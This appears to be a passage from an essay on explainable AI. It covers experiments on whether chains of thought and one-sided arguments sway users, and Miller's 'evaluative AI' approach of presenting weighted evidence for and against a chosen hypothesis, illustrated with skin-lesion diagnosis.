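Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table partly supports this for one-sided arguments, but not for chains of thought. People who read the full chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four percentage points is about four judgements.

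The helpfulness ratings show more clearly how plausibility can differ from faithfulness. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helpful, which a different model had written after R1 had answered, but only 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought, which were the only explanations R1 had produced on the way to its answer. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time. Their judgements were correct 56 per cent of the time in these cases, compared with 67 per cent when they found the chain of thought unhelpful.

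OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' chains of thought. A summary may be easier to read, but it adds another step at which a cause of the model's answer can be left out.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, accepts that explaining a program's recommendations has done little to stop people relying on them too much or too little. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

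Miller argues that most XAI, including contrastive explanation, resembles Bluster. When a program explains why it chose P rather than Q, it gives evidence for P and against Q. A user who suspects that Q is right never sees the evidence for it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the program provides evidence on both sides, usually without recommending anything.

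His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the physician selects one, basal cell carcinoma. The program then lists the evidence for this diagnosis (the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The physician can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

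Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In a study by Rudolph, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

One way to measure such evidence is its weight:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence given the hypothesis) / P(evidence given that the hypothesis is false)]

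A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, bleeding occurs in 40 per cent of basal cell carcinomas and 10 per cent of other lesions, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. Asymmetry occurs in 20 per cent of the carcinomas and 60 per cent of other lesions, so its weight is the natural logarithm of ⅓, or about -1.1. If the two signs are independent, the weights add up to about 0.3, which slightly favours the diagnosis. Unlike a single certainty factor, the separate weights show the physician that one sign supports the diagnosis and the other counts against it.

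In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built a system on this measure and tested it with people. Those who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They were also slightly more likely to reject good advice than people who received recommendations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to images of skin lesions, showing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

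Two other experiments come close to testing the idea, although both kept the recommendation. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference from people who saw only the answer was about seven judgements. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the words that supported each verdict on a review, and found no significant difference from highlighting one side. They also tried showing the second side only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with those recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve.

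Miller acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that a responsible person has time to consider. He also says his four findings about human explanation still apply to it. But the explanations now account for the patient's symptoms instead of the program's diagnosis.

This reduces the problem of faithfulness, because a physician can check whether a lesion bleeds without knowing anything about the program. But the program still determines which diagnoses to highlight and how much each sign counts. If it has learned to rely on something irrelevant in the image, listing only medically sensible signs would hide a flaw that a faithful list of evidence would expose.
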